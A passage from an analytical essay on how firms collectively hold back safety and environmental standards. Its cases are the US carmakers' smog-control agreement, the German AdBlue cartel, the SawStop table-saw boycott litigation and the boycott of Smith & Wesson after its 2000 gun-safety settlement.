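S. Smith Griswold, who ran air pollution control for Los Angeles County, argued against the agreement in a June 1964 speech. He said that ten years of cooperation had apparently served to guarantee that "no manufacturer would break ranks" and bring competition into pollution control. Pop History Dig reports that Nader, then starting his career as a consumer advocate, alerted Griswold to the possible antitrust violation and briefed the Justice Department. In January 1965 the county asked the US Attorney General to take legal action.

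A grand jury heard evidence for 18 months without issuing an indictment. The Justice Department rejected its prosecutors' advice to bring criminal charges, partly because it usually reserved them for blatant offences such as price-fixing. On 10 January 1969 it filed a civil suit against the association, GM, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls.

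The carmakers replied that they had only done what the government wanted. TIME reported that federal officials had encouraged them to develop antipollution devices together, and that Chrysler warned the suit would "inevitably inhibit" such work. Their lawyer, Lloyd Cutler, told the court that he knew of no earlier case against an industry for exchanging technology to solve a public health problem. The *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), which General Motors and the other defendants filed in a later case, includes an official commendation of the four carmakers for their contributions to California's emissions programme.

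This is a good defence of the joint research. Sharing results can save each company from repeating the others' failures, and may be the only way to get companies to study a problem that doesn't affect their sales. The argument is much weaker for the agreed launch dates, because companies can do research together and still let each member sell the result when it is ready.

The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation. In October 1969 Judge Jesse Curtis approved a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept, without deciding whether the companies had broken the law. His reasons appear in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. States and cities that wanted to sue for triple damages could have used a judgment against the carmakers after a trial as evidence, but the law does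 not allow that with a consent decree. Several asked the judge to require the companies to admit liability. The companies said they would not settle on those terms, and he did not require it.

Fifteen states went directly to the Supreme Court in 1970. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) repeated the main allegations and sought an order requiring the companies to develop cleaner cars faster. The courts consolidated dozens of such suits in California, where a judge dismissed 34 of 38 in 1973. He said that antitrust law gave him no power to make carmakers solve the smog problem.

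### What the decree allowed after 1982

The 1969 decree barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from presenting a joint position to regulators. In August 1981 the Justice Department agreed to relax it. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected, and Judge Curtis set the deal aside because the department had neither explained the change nor invited public comments, as the law required. The Environmental Law Reporter (1982) published his order.

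A revised decree followed in November 1982. It still banned agreements to hold back pollution controls, to delay installing them, or not to file individual statements with regulators. The companies could now do lawful joint research and send regulators a joint statement. They could also agree to share future patents, restrict publicity about research or assess an outsider's patents together, but had to send the Justice Department a copy of any such agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California again made no findings and set the decree to expire after five years.

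The revised decree treats an agreement on timing as harmful in itself, and the other parts of a ceiling as useful but in need of oversight. That seems about right, because the clearest harm in the smog case came from the agreed dates. Joint action on emissions can also raise standards, but antitrust officials still investigated four carmakers that accepted stricter limits from California in 2019, as the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Preliminary Review of Allegations Concerning the Antitrust Division's Handling of the Automakers* (2024) recounts.

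### Ford's cleaner trucks

Carmakers may also limit themselves to a common standard without a contract or committee. In May 1999 Ford said it expected some of its trucks to meet the stricter emission limits for cars the following year. Keith Bradsher of *The New York Times* reported that, according to some car executives, the Detroit companies had until recently kept a "gentleman's agreement" not to compete on environmental issues. Ford had been breaking it since early 1998 by publicly exceeding federal requirements.

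The executives were unnamed, and companies that each saw no profit in cleaner trucks would have behaved in much the same way without an understanding. Bradsher wrote that Ford's conduct annoyed executives at rival companies, but annoyance alone does not harm a firm, so the episode is poor evidence of punishment. If the understanding existed, it was much weaker than the smog agreement, because it left Ford free to launch when it liked and keep the credit.

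### The German AdBlue cartel

The best-proved agreement among carmakers not to exceed a common standard involved three German companies. In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014 to avoid competing on how well their diesel cars cleaned their exhaust. All three admitted taking part.

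Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Many diesel cars reduce them by spraying a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Up to a point, more AdBlue removes more nitrogen oxides, but the car must carry it in a separate tank. A large tank takes up space, while drivers have to refill a small one more often.

At regular technical meetings, the three companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills, and reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption. These sound like dull engineering details, but together they limit how much cleaning a car can do. Suppose that every company fits a 16-litre tank and promises 16,000 kilometres between refills. No car can then use more than an average of 1 litre per 1,000 kilometres. A company that wanted to use twice as much would need a 32-litre tank, or would have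 to ask its customers to refill every 8,000 kilometres. (These numbers are invented.)

Without this information, each company would have had to guess what the others were planning. A rival might fit a larger tank and advertise a cleaner car, or go further between refills, so the safest choice would have been to build something better than the law required. Once each company knew the others' tank sizes and ranges, it could do the minimum without worrying about being outdone.

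The Commission found that the companies had the technology to reduce emissions below the legal limit and had agreed not to compete on doing so. EU law prohibits some agreements for their purpose, whatever their effects, so the Commission did not have to measure how much extra pollution this one caused, and its decision does not establish the amount. Volkswagen objected that no customers had been harmed. The case did not depend on threats or retaliation either. One would expect this, because the agreement had removed the reason to break ranks.

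The Commission fined the companies a total of €875,189,000. This was the first time it had punished a cartel purely for restricting technical development. It also told the companies which kinds of technical cooperation were lawful.

Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel. Under the Commission's leniency policy, the first member to come forward with enough evidence can escape the fine entirely, which saved Daimler about €727 million. Members that provide useful evidence later can have their fines cut by up to half. Volkswagen received 45% off for cooperating and paid about €502 million, while BMW paid about €373 million.

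Leniency makes a secret agreement to limit standards harder to maintain, since every member has to worry that another will confess first. It also rewards a firm for breaking ranks when the other members would most like to punish it. The American carmakers of the 1960s had no such incentive to confess, because the Justice Department did not adopt a leniency programme until 1978. Immunity protects a firm from the Commission's fine but not from lawsuits by customers. It also does not help a firm whose rivals stick to a low standard out of habit, because then there is no cartel to report.

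## How table-saw makers responded to a safety technology

The carmakers' agreements held back companies that were developing devices themselves, whereas the table-saw makers were dealing with an outsider. SawStop, a small Oregon company, had already built a safety device and wanted to license it to them. None of the big makers ended up with a licence. SawStop later sued, alleging they had agreed that all of them would adopt the technology or none would.

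### How the device works

A table saw has a motor-driven blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it. SawStop's device puts a small electrical signal on the blade and monitors it. The human body conducts electricity much better than wood and stores much more charge, so the signal stays the same while the blade cuts wood but changes as soon as skin touches it.

A surge of current then burns through a thin wire that holds back a spring. The spring pushes a block of aluminium or plastic into the blade's teeth, which bite into it and jam. According to SawStop's (2014) complaint against the makers, the blade typically stops within 3 milliseconds, about 100 times faster than a person could react, and drops below the table. The user usually gets a small nick.

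### What table-saw injuries cost

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that regulates household products, estimated that US emergency departments treated 33,450 blade injuries a year in 2007 and 2008. About 12% of them, or roughly 4,000 a year, were amputations. The CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposed rule, cites a 2017 special study that estimated 26,500 emergency cases, including 2,800 amputations. It also cites the agency's regular survey, which estimated about 30,000 cases for 2021, with a margin of error of nearly 6,000, and found no clear trend since 2010.

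SawStop's complaint cites a CPSC estimate of 67,300 medically treated injuries a year, costing $2.36 billion, or about $35,000 each. With some 10 million saws in use, each lasting ten years, that comes to more than $2,000 over the life of a saw, while a typical saw cost $250 to $500. The National Consumers League, which supported SawStop in court, puts the annual cost above $4 billion, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*.

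Before SawStop appeared, table-saw makers shared a position on injuries from the saws. When the CPSC raised the problem in 1998, their trade association, the Power Tool Institute, answered that users needed education and that the existing blade guard was the best available for most cuts. It planned to send safety videos to high-school workshop teachers.

### The alleged boycott

Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented the device in 1999. In August 2000 he and his partners took a prototype to a trade show in Atlanta and pushed a hot dog into the spinning blade, which stopped after nicking it. They did not make saws, so they offered manufacturers a licence for about 8% of the wholesale price. Ryobi's lawyer said the company should adopt the device "fast as they can."

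Other reactions were hostile. *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (Agee and Wynn, 2018), the ruling that ended SawStop's lawsuit, describes a warning that a Black & Decker official gave Gass in October 2000. The official said that if SawStop asked the CPSC to make the device compulsory, the industry would "get together and squish" it. In February 2001, Daniel Lanier, who coordinated Black & Decker's defence against product-liability suits, told a legal conference that if nobody adopted the device within a couple of years, makers could argue in court that it was not viable.

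The Power Tool Institute held its annual meeting on 5 and 6 October 2001. SawStop alleges that makers that together had at least 80% of US table-saw sales met separately to decide on a joint response to its safety device, because they feared that if one of them adopted it, injured customers would sue the others for leaving it out. They allegedly agreed that either all of them would adopt the device or none would, decided that none would, and promised to keep the discussion secret.

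SawStop's main witness was David Peot, a retired Ryobi engineering director, who described the meeting at a product-liability trial in 2010. He agreed that makers without the device could have been in "real legal trouble" if a major competitor had adopted it.

SawStop's talks with four makers all failed within a year, as its complaint describes:

| Maker | Sign of interest | How the talks ended |
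|---|---|---|
| Bosch | Its own evaluation in August 2001 found that the device would greatly reduce the severity of injuries | Stopped considering a licence in September 2001 |
| Emerson | Negotiated a draft licence with royalties of up to 8% | Broke off around January 2002, giving reasons that SawStop considered pretexts |
| Ryobi | An executive signed a licence on 18 January 2002, starting at 3% | Promised to correct a small ambiguity in the text, then stopped replying |
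| Black & Decker | An employee called a deal "inevitable" in August 2001 | Offered 1%, asked SawStop to cover various risks, and ended talks in June 2002 |

These dates do not fit the alleged agreement neatly. Bosch lost interest before the October meeting, and Ryobi signed a licence three months after it. SawStop says this is because the makers deliberately gave different excuses at different times. A simpler explanation for Ryobi is that senior managers rejected a deal that its marketing chief had signed. SawStop acknowledges in its complaint that Ryobi's engineers were keen but had neither a budget nor senior management's approval. However, Agee and Wynn write that Bosch's talks collapsed at about the same time as Ryobi's, which would fit the alleged agreement better.

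### Why "all or none" tends to mean none

Under an all-or-none agreement, every firm might still adopt the safeguard, but they have little reason to. If they all adopt it at once, they pay for it without winning customers from one another, as with the carmakers' agreed launch dates. Owners of older saws could also cite the new ones in court.

Liability can also favour adoption, because safer saws should lead to fewer lawsuits. The president of Emerson told Gass that the company needed to make safe saws for this reason. But the savings would come slowly, as customers replaced their old saws, while a manufacturer would immediately face redesign costs and extra legal risk from saws already sold.

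The alleged agreement would therefore have limited how far makers went on safety even without a threat to punish one that broke it. The closest thing to a penalty in the complaint is a rule that a maker that stayed out would lose access to what the others shared about SawStop and about defending injury suits. That could hurt a company facing many such suits.

### The makers' account

The makers denied agreeing to boycott SawStop. They argued in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit that each had used its own business judgement, citing the varied course of the licence talks as evidence.

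The saw makers had ordinary reasons to hesitate. An 8% royalty would come to $16 on a saw that wholesaled for $200, on top of the cost of parts and redesign. Gass himself told *The Oregonian* in 2004 that makers did not want to refit their production lines, although he thought fear of lawsuits mattered more. Nobody had yet sold a saw with the device, and even SawStop estimated that putting it on every table saw could take until 2008. Domeny, a Bosch engineer who chaired the alleged October session, worried that users would stop using blade guards and that the device would do little about kickback, in which the saw throws the wood back at the user.

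These doubts were reasonable in 2001, though the makers had already answered some of them with their own tests. In an evaluation that August, Domeny estimated that the device would make accidents about 95% less severe when the user was feeding wood, about 90% when the user reached or slipped, and about 50% in kickback. By 2014 it was hard to call the technology untested. SawStop had a list of more than 2,000 incidents in which a user touched the blade, and in over 95% of them the user needed no more than a bandage, though the company compiled the list itself and may have left out some failures.

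The guards the makers preferred have a poorer record. The industry's voluntary standard has required improved modular guards on new table saws since 2010, yet the CPSC found no significant fall in injuries through 2021. One reason may be that users remove the guards. In the Power Tool Institute's own analysis of 299 accidents, about a third involved saws with the new guards, and more than half of those users had taken the guard off.

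The makers also disputed the motive. They argued that any maker afraid of being sued for lacking the device would have hurried to get a licence when SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004, and none did. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit was not persuaded. SawStop's lawyers had told it that the company's sales made up less than 1% of the market, so the big makers could still dismiss the device as a fringe product. That would have been much harder if Ryobi or Black & Decker had licensed it.

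The two sides disagree most about the outcome of the October 2001 meeting. Judge Claude Hilton, who first heard SawStop's case, read Peot's testimony as describing only a joint research project. Agee and Wynn, who had the evidence the two sides later exchanged, described a vote to pool test data and develop a finger-sensing technology to rival SawStop's. In December 2003 the Justice Department published notice of a joint venture with this aim. Its members would share any resulting patents.

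Unlike a promise never to adopt a safety device, a plan to build a rival one could have given customers a choice and saved the makers a royalty. But because the venture's members would share the patents, none of them could have used the research to get ahead of the others, much as with the carmakers' cross-licence. SawStop called the venture a smokescreen. When SawStop sued in February 2014, none of the makers had put a saw with such a device on the market.

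### What the courts decided

SawStop sued nearly two dozen companies, and Judge Hilton dismissed the whole case in July 2014. In 2015 the Fourth Circuit revived the boycott claim against the makers whose conduct the complaint described in enough detail. The Supreme Court declined in a one-line order to hear the makers' appeal (*Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc. v. SD3, LLC*, 2016).

The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of SawStop's claims about Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private organisation that writes the voluntary standard for table saws. In December 2002 Gass had asked UL to require his technology on all table saws. SawStop alleged that the makers voted as a bloc to defeat this proposal and later promoted guard designs that raised SawStop's costs. The judges saw only ordinary participation in standard-setting, which is lawful unless firms use improper means to distort the process.

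The boycott claim then failed because SawStop had sued too late. Antitrust plaintiffs have four years to sue, and SawStop lost its licence deals in 2002. It argued that the makers had hidden their agreement, so the four years should run from Peot's testimony in February 2010. In April 2018 the Fourth Circuit held instead that SawStop knew enough to sue by December 2003 at the latest, when the Justice Department published the notice about the joint venture, and that its time had run out by 2007.

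Gass's own words counted against him. Agee and Wynn point out that he publicly accused the makers of colluding in 2004. Two years later he asked the law firm Quinn Emanuel to take an antitrust case for a share of the winnings. The firm replied that SawStop might well have a good claim, but declined and warned about the time limit. (It represented SawStop in the 2018 appeal.)

No court has decided whether the makers boycotted SawStop. The 2018 opinion refers repeatedly to their "collusion", but at that stage the judges had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to SawStop, and they expressly left open whether the makers had used fraud to hide a boycott.

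### SawStop's patents and the Bosch saw

SawStop at first wanted other companies to use its device, because each one would pay it a royalty. When the saw makers refused, it began selling its own saws, and a rival with similar protection could then take its customers. SawStop now had a reason to keep competitors out, and it could use its patents to do so.

By 2015 Bosch had developed a saw called the REAXX, which also detected contact with the blade and limited the injury. That July SawStop asked the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents, to bar the REAXX. In January 2017 the commission found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents and prohibited it from importing and selling the saw.

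The CPSC had tested both saws by pushing an artificial finger into the blade at 1 metre per second. SawStop's saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep and Bosch's cut 1.8 to 2.5. The order therefore barred a device that had protected the test finger about as well as SawStop's. Patents exist to let inventors exclude copies, and Bosch had turned down a licence in 2001, so this does not show that SawStop did anything wrong.

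### The attempt at a mandatory rule

Gass and his partners asked the CPSC in April 2003 to require protection against blade contact on all table saws. The agency opened a rulemaking in October 2011. In 2015 and 2016, UL put similar requirements to a vote for its voluntary standard, but both proposals failed despite the support of CPSC staff. The CPSC published its own proposal in May 2017.

A revised proposal in November 2023 would have required every table saw to limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres in the artificial-finger test. The agency expected this to prevent or reduce the severity of about 49,000 injuries a year, with net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion.

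Under new leadership, the CPSC announced on 20 August 2025 that it would drop the rule (Woodworking Network, *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*). In September, the Federal Trade Commission also called for the rule to be dropped, objecting that it would make manufacturers use one company's patented technology. The withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). This left the US without a mandatory rule in 2026, and the CPSC would have to publish a new proposal to revive it.

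When the CPSC announced the withdrawal, acting chairman Peter Feldman explained that he objected to rules that reduce consumer choice or "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". TTS Tooltechnic Systems, a foreign company, had bought SawStop. The CPSC later listed the decision among its achievements, claiming to have prevented a table-saw monopoly.

The worry about monopoly had some basis. The proposal set a level of protection and did not require SawStop's device, but the Bosch case had shown that a company could meet that level and still lose its market because of a patent. The worry was weaker by 2023, when two SawStop patents had expired and Felder was selling a different system, which senses an approaching hand and uses magnets to drop the blade. But Felder offered it only on its most expensive sliding saw, and the expiry of two patents did not show that a rival could build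 a cheap saw with similar protection without risking a patent suit.

### Whether the makers or the patents delayed adoption more

The makers' refusals probably caused more of the delay than SawStop's patents did, because they came first and lasted longer. From 2000 to 2002 SawStop asked companies to license its patents, and the licence that Ryobi signed began at a 3% royalty. The makers then went more than a decade without selling a comparable saw. The clearest case of a patent keeping such a saw off the market came only in 2017.

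The patents also had an earlier, less direct effect. Because of them, each maker had to pay SawStop or invent something different, and they may have slowed the joint venture. But Gass might not have developed the device without the prospect of patents.

It is unclear how much of the delay an agreement caused. If each maker would have refused the technology anyway, the alleged agreement made no difference. It would have mattered most if it stopped Ryobi, because adoption by one large maker would have put the others under the legal pressure they feared. SawStop estimates that, without a boycott, every new table saw would have had its technology by 2008. That seems optimistic, because small bench saws make up about 79% of the market and sell for as little as $129, so the extra parts would have raised their price noticeably. CPSC staff later showed that a 33-pound battery-powered saw could survive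 the sudden stop, but they did not test a complete system on it.

The government was also slow. The CPSC took more than 14 years to propose a rule in response to SawStop's petition, then abandoned it eight years later. A rule would have required every maker to protect its users, so none would have had to fear being the only one without the device. It would also have made SawStop's patents more valuable, and the terms for licensing them to rivals even more important.

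## The boycott of Smith and Wesson after its gun-safety settlement

Smith & Wesson was the largest handgun maker in the United States when it settled with the government in March 2000 and promised to change how it designed and sold guns. Most of the pressure on the company was public, and much of it came from its own customers, whereas the saw makers allegedly met in secret to shut SawStop out.

### The lawsuits and the secret talks

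New Orleans sued Smith & Wesson in October 1998. Dozens of cities and counties then sued gun makers, copying the lawsuits that had pushed tobacco companies into a settlement. By early 2000 Smith & Wesson faced more than 30 suits, according to Smoking Gun's history of the case, *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*.

At first, several gun makers negotiated together. In July 1999, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began private talks with companies including Colt and Smith & Wesson. The makers insisted on bringing in their trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), which resisted the proposals much more than they had, and the talks produced no agreement.

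That December Andrew Cuomo, who ran the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), threatened to sue the gun makers on behalf of public housing authorities. One of his lawyers called five makers, and only Ed Shultz, Smith & Wesson's chief executive, responded. Shultz demanded absolute secrecy, so they met at airports and at the US Mint. In February Shultz brought in Paul Jannuzzo, Glock's general counsel. Jannuzzo doubted that anyone could build a smart gun, which only an authorised person can fire, and by Cuomo's account Glock left the talks in early March. Another press account, *Smith & Wesson Retools Image as Lawsuits Falter*, reports that Glock ended talks only after 17 March, when Smith & Wesson's deal became public.

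Shultz signed because he thought the lawsuits could destroy the company. He told Hausman, a columnist for the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*, that the agreement amounted to government extortion but was Smith & Wesson's best chance of survival. Tomkins, its British owner, also wanted the legal trouble settled because it planned to sell the company.

### What Smith & Wesson promised

Under the Treasury Department and HUD's *Settlement Document* (2000), the company had to:

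- supply an external lock with every gun within 60 days, and build a lock into every gun within 24 months;
- spend 2% of its annual firearms revenue on smart-gun technology, and include it in all new designs within 36 months;
- sell only through dealers who accepted a code of conduct. They had to train their staff, lock up their stock at night, sell only to people who had passed a safety course or exam, and make anyone buying several handguns wait 14 days for all but the first.

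In return, the cities that signed would drop their suits against the company, and the federal government and two states promised not to sue.

The agreement protected Smith & Wesson from having to take on the most expensive commitments alone. The company had to put smart-gun technology in its existing designs only if the eight companies with the largest US sales agreed to do the same. If other makers accepted stricter terms, Smith & Wesson had to match them only once it and those makers together had at least half of US handgun sales. Its own share was about a fifth, so the others would have needed about 30%.

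Many of the promises were not new. Walsh (2000), in *Gun Industry Views Pact as Threat to Its Unity*, reported that nearly all makers already shipped guns with external locks. Josh Horowitz, director of a group supporting lawsuits against the industry, told her that the settlement was "no big deal" for safety.

The dealer code was a bigger change. One clause required dealers to sell "only firearms that comport with the design criteria of this Agreement". Government officials said that the code covered every gun in the shop. *Is gun maker's deal with U.S. off target?* (Weisman, 2000) reported that in April Smith & Wesson published a "clarification" that it covered only the company's own guns. The agreement's text seems to support the government's reading, because it limits the rule on electronic stock records to the products of makers that signed but puts no such limit on the rule on designs.

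If the government was right, a shop that wanted to keep selling Smith & Wesson guns would have had to stop selling any Ruger or Taurus pistol that lacked the required features. Hausman estimates that about 22,000 shops stocked Smith & Wesson. The settlement could therefore have imposed its standard on rival manufacturers through their own dealers, in addition to making their guns look less safe by comparison.

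They also worried about juries. A lawyer involved in the city suits told Walsh that jurors would treat the deal as an admission that Smith & Wesson had needed stricter rules. The agreement states that it admits no liability, but jurors might still have seen it as an admission.

### Who punished the company

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's most powerful gun owners' group, and the NSSF condemned the settlement within days. NRA-ILA, the NRA's lobbying arm, called it "an act of craven self-interest" and stressed that Smith & Wesson was British-owned. Robert Delfay, head of the NSSF, told Walsh that it "fractures the unity we had since the first lawsuit was filed". Each group could have issued its statement without coordinating with anyone else, although the NSSF was speaking for Smith & Wesson's competitors.

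Gun owners openly organised a boycott. Smoking Gun blames the NRA for instigating it, but the NRA did not call for one in its published attack on the settlement. Gun Owners of America, a smaller group, did ask its 200,000 members to stop buying the company's guns. Reason's *Gun Dealers* quotes an e-mail in which Joseph Olson, a law professor, argued that the company would not survive if everyone stopped buying its products until the end of 2001. The version Quartz reproduces suggests Glock and Taurus as alternatives.

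Customers were well placed to punish Smith & Wesson because, unlike the rivals in the earlier worked example, they had little reason to wait for others to act. A gun owner who bought a Glock instead gave up very little, and an angry one may have been glad to switch. The boycott therefore didn't need an association to collect dues or decide who would act.

Customers also put pressure on Gun Tests, a magazine for gun buyers. Its editor's article *Boycott Smith & Wesson?* reports that the magazine had received nearly 100 messages about the settlement, all of them hostile. Two subscribers demanded that it not spend a cent of their money on testing or even mentioning the company's products. Quartz reports that callers threatened to assassinate Smith & Wesson's chief executive, Ed Shultz, and that one spoke of shooting him at his desk.

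Dealers had reasons of their own to drop the brand. A Florida shop owner told *The Wall Street Journal* that he could not afford a safe big enough for his 1,000 pistols. Mark McCord, who owned a shop in Georgia, told Hausman that nobody would go through so much trouble "to carry one line of handguns". Each dealer could decide alone to drop the brand, especially if customers no longer wanted the guns.

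The most important distributor to object was RSR, a Florida wholesaler that reportedly accounted for about a quarter of Smith & Wesson's sales. *Gun Maker's Accord on Curbs Brings Industry Pressure* (*The New York Times*, 2000) reported that RSR would stop distributing the company's guns. A day later, *Conn. Subpoenas Firms in Gun Antitrust Probe* (Slevin and Walsh, 2000) reported that RSR had not decided whether to renew its contract and would honour the existing one until the end of the year. RSR said it had acted independently (Christoffersen, *Gun Industry Punishment Probe Grows*).

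The Chicago law firm Wildman, Harrold, Allen & Dixon, which had long represented Smith & Wesson jointly with Ruger and Colt, also dropped the company as a client. The firm may have acted without outside pressure, since the settlement may have put Smith & Wesson's interests in conflict with those of clients that had not settled. Those clients may also have asked the firm to choose. Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, said he had received reports of attempts to discourage lawyers from working for Smith & Wesson.

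Some organisers of shooting matches told Smith & Wesson to stay away. Slevin and Walsh also report that gun magazines quoted advertisers who promised to withdraw their ads if the magazines kept accepting Smith & Wesson's.

The advertising threat would have benefited more from coordination than any of the other sanctions. A magazine would not want to lose the largest handgun maker as a customer to keep one small advertiser, but it might accept that loss if several large advertisers threatened to leave together. James Rill, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told Slevin and Walsh that a private agreement among competitors to pull their advertising could face an antitrust challenge. Their article does not name the advertisers or show that they had such an agreement.

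### How much damage the boycott did

The boycott took time to show. In April Shultz knew of only two dealers who had left and had seen no fall in sales. The company's position then got much worse:

| Date | What happened | Other possible causes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | The company stopped making guns for most of the month | The usual summer lull | Hausman |
| By September 2000 | Shultz left as chief executive | Tomkins was selling its consumer businesses | Smoking Gun |
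| October 2000 | The company laid off 125 workers, about 15% of its staff | Weak demand for handguns | Quartz |
| The year after the deal | Sales fell by nearly 40% | Weak demand for handguns | Smoking Gun |
| May 2001 | Tomkins sold the company for $15 million, after paying over $100 million in 1987 | Weak demand and unresolved lawsuits | Smoking Gun |

The company partly blamed the boycott for the July shutdown, saying that some customers' reaction to the agreement had made the summer lull worse. The 40% figure is less reliable because Smoking Gun takes it from a 2013 *Business Insider* article, not from company accounts.

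Handgun sales were also falling across the country. In May 2001 the owner of one of Georgia's biggest gun shops told ABC News, in *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry*, that his sales had dropped by about 20% in a year. ABC suggested that falling crime had reduced demand for guns for self-defence. One shop is a poor measure of a national market, but if all makers' sales had fallen by 20%, Smith & Wesson's would have dropped from 100 to 80 without a boycott. The boycott would then account for the further drop to 60, only half of the total decline.

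Accounts also differ on how well the company was doing before the deal. NRA-ILA's *S&W* (2003), a summary of a newspaper article, describes it as facing "sliding sales" when it signed. But according to *Issue in Depth*, a collection of press coverage, Shultz and other executives had said not long before that business had never been better. If they were right, the fall started from an unusually good year. The boycott probably did serious damage, but I doubt it caused the whole 40% fall.

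The sale price is even harder to interpret. Walsh reported in March 2000 that Tomkins already wanted to sell but could not find a buyer while dozens of lawsuits were pending, and the agreement removed only about half of them. "Ousted" may also be too strong for Shultz's departure. Quartz reported he moved to another part of Tomkins, and he was already president of Murray, another of its companies.

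Officials tried to make up for the lost sales by steering police orders to Smith & Wesson. Americans bought about 2.5 million handguns a year, roughly 500,000 of them from the company, so a 40% fall would mean losing 200,000 sales. Police forces bought about 625,000 handguns a year, very few of them from Smith & Wesson, and officials would have had to redirect nearly a third of those purchases to make up the loss. Several cities, including Atlanta and Detroit, agreed to favour the company, but officials admitted that existing contracts and the law made switching difficult.

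### The antitrust inquiries and the makers' lawsuit

Within two weeks of the settlement, Connecticut, New York and Maryland began investigating whether the industry had conspired against Smith & Wesson. California, Florida and Massachusetts soon joined. Blumenthal said the investigators had issued more than 20 subpoenas, and he cited reports of communication among companies and threats over magazine advertising.

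Delfay called the boycott a consumer backlash and said the businesses involved had acted independently. A spokesman for Gun Owners of America told Christoffersen that the industry was too fragmented to collude.

*Reason* magazine argued that the investigators seemed to think the law required people to do business with Smith & Wesson. Dealers were free to reject the new terms they had been offered, which might bind their whole shop. This is a strong defence of the dealers and of RSR. It is also hard to see why anyone should have to buy a particular brand of gun, and US law gives political boycotts some protection. But this defence does not cover competitors who agree with each other to refuse to do business with a company. The lost lawyers and the advertising threats therefore deserved investigation, though Spitzer and Blumenthal were awkward choices to lead the inquiry because they had signed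 the settlement themselves.

The makers soon made a similar accusation against the officials. On 22 March, 29 cities and counties and three state attorneys general had formed a coalition to give preference in police gun purchases to makers that adopted the new standards (HUD, *29 Cities & Counties and Three State Attorneys General Join with Clinton*, 2000). Spitzer said the aim was to "squeeze manufacturers like a pincers". On 26 April the NSSF and seven makers (Beretta, Browning, Colt, Glock, SIG Arms, Ruger and Taurus) sued Cuomo, Spitzer, Blumenthal and officials of 14 municipalities for conspiring to restrain trade.

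This coalition was trying to make Smith & Wesson's terms a minimum standard by withholding business from gun makers that did not meet them. Some officials elsewhere shared the makers' objections. In a letter included in NRA-ILA's *Two Responses to Attorney General Elliot Spitzer* (2000), Alabama's attorney general, Bill Pryor, told Spitzer that favouring one supplier would undermine competitive bidding and increase the risk of corruption.

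The state inquiries do not seem to have led to an antitrust case against the gun makers, and no court appears to have decided whether either side organised an illegal boycott.

### Why no other maker signed

Glock briefly considered joining the agreement, then refused on 21 March. In December 2000 Smith & Wesson was still the only maker to have settled, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Gunmakers not about to run up white flag*. Spitzer had warned, in comments to *The New York Times*, that officials could not credibly ask other companies to sign if the first to do so was "left out to dry".

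The boycott gave other gun makers a good reason to stay out of the settlement, but they might have stayed out anyway. A week after the deal, lawyers for at least 12 municipalities told the Wall Street Journal that their clients might not accept it, so a company that joined could take on all the new obligations and still have to go to trial. Makers that fought the suits also looked increasingly likely to win. By December, judges had dismissed six of the city suits, and state legislatures had blocked several more.

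Cuomo later blamed the deal's failure mostly on the presidential election. He recalled that other makers stopped negotiating because they expected George W. Bush to protect them from lawsuits if he won. Cuomo had an interest in blaming politics, but the makers guessed right. Bush won, and his administration backed away from the agreement in 2001, and nobody ever enforced it.

In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which gave the gun industry broad immunity from such suits. At a House hearing, a supporter of immunity quoted John Coale, a lawyer on the cities' side, who had told Walsh that the legal fees alone could bankrupt the industry. The last of the city suits, which Gary, Indiana, had filed in 1999, ended in defeat by January 2026, according to NRA-ILA.

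Smith & Wesson eventually returned to the industry's common position. In 2012 it agreed to sponsor an NRA programme for four years. *What Happened When a Major Gun Company Crossed the NRA* (Childress, 2015) reports that the NRA also admitted the company's chief executive, James Debney, to a circle reserved for people who give at least $1 million.

### Threats against shops over the Armatix smart gun

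In 2014, gun owners also pressured shops over the Armatix iP1, a German pistol that would fire only when it was close to a matching wristwatch. The Oak Tree Gun Club in California faced a furious reaction to reports that it was selling the gun, and denied having sold it. In Maryland, Andy Raymond of Engage Armament announced that he would sell it, received death threats, and quickly dropped the plan.

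The anger had much to do with a 2002 New Jersey law that would have let the state's gun shops sell no handguns except smart ones, starting about three years after the first smart handgun went on sale anywhere in the United States. A single sale in Maryland could therefore have restricted what people in New Jersey could buy, much as Smith & Wesson's dealer code could have kept other makers' guns out of shops.

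A small shop was also an easier target than Smith & Wesson, because a day or two of threatening calls could outweigh any likely profit from one unusual pistol. New Jersey's original mandate was meant to speed up the adoption of smart guns, but it gave their opponents a strong reason to stop the first sale. In 2019, the state replaced it with a requirement that shops offer at least one smart gun.

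## Secrecy pacts and joint legal defence in tobacco and chemicals

Firms can also maintain a shared public position by promising one another not to publish what they know about a hazard. A company that wants to warn the public then has to break the agreement, and its rivals may be able to sue it. In 1972 American and European chemical makers made such a pact about vinyl chloride, a gas that causes cancer. Cigarette makers agreed not to do some kinds of research, and they shared legal files that no company could release alone.

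### Early warnings about vinyl chloride

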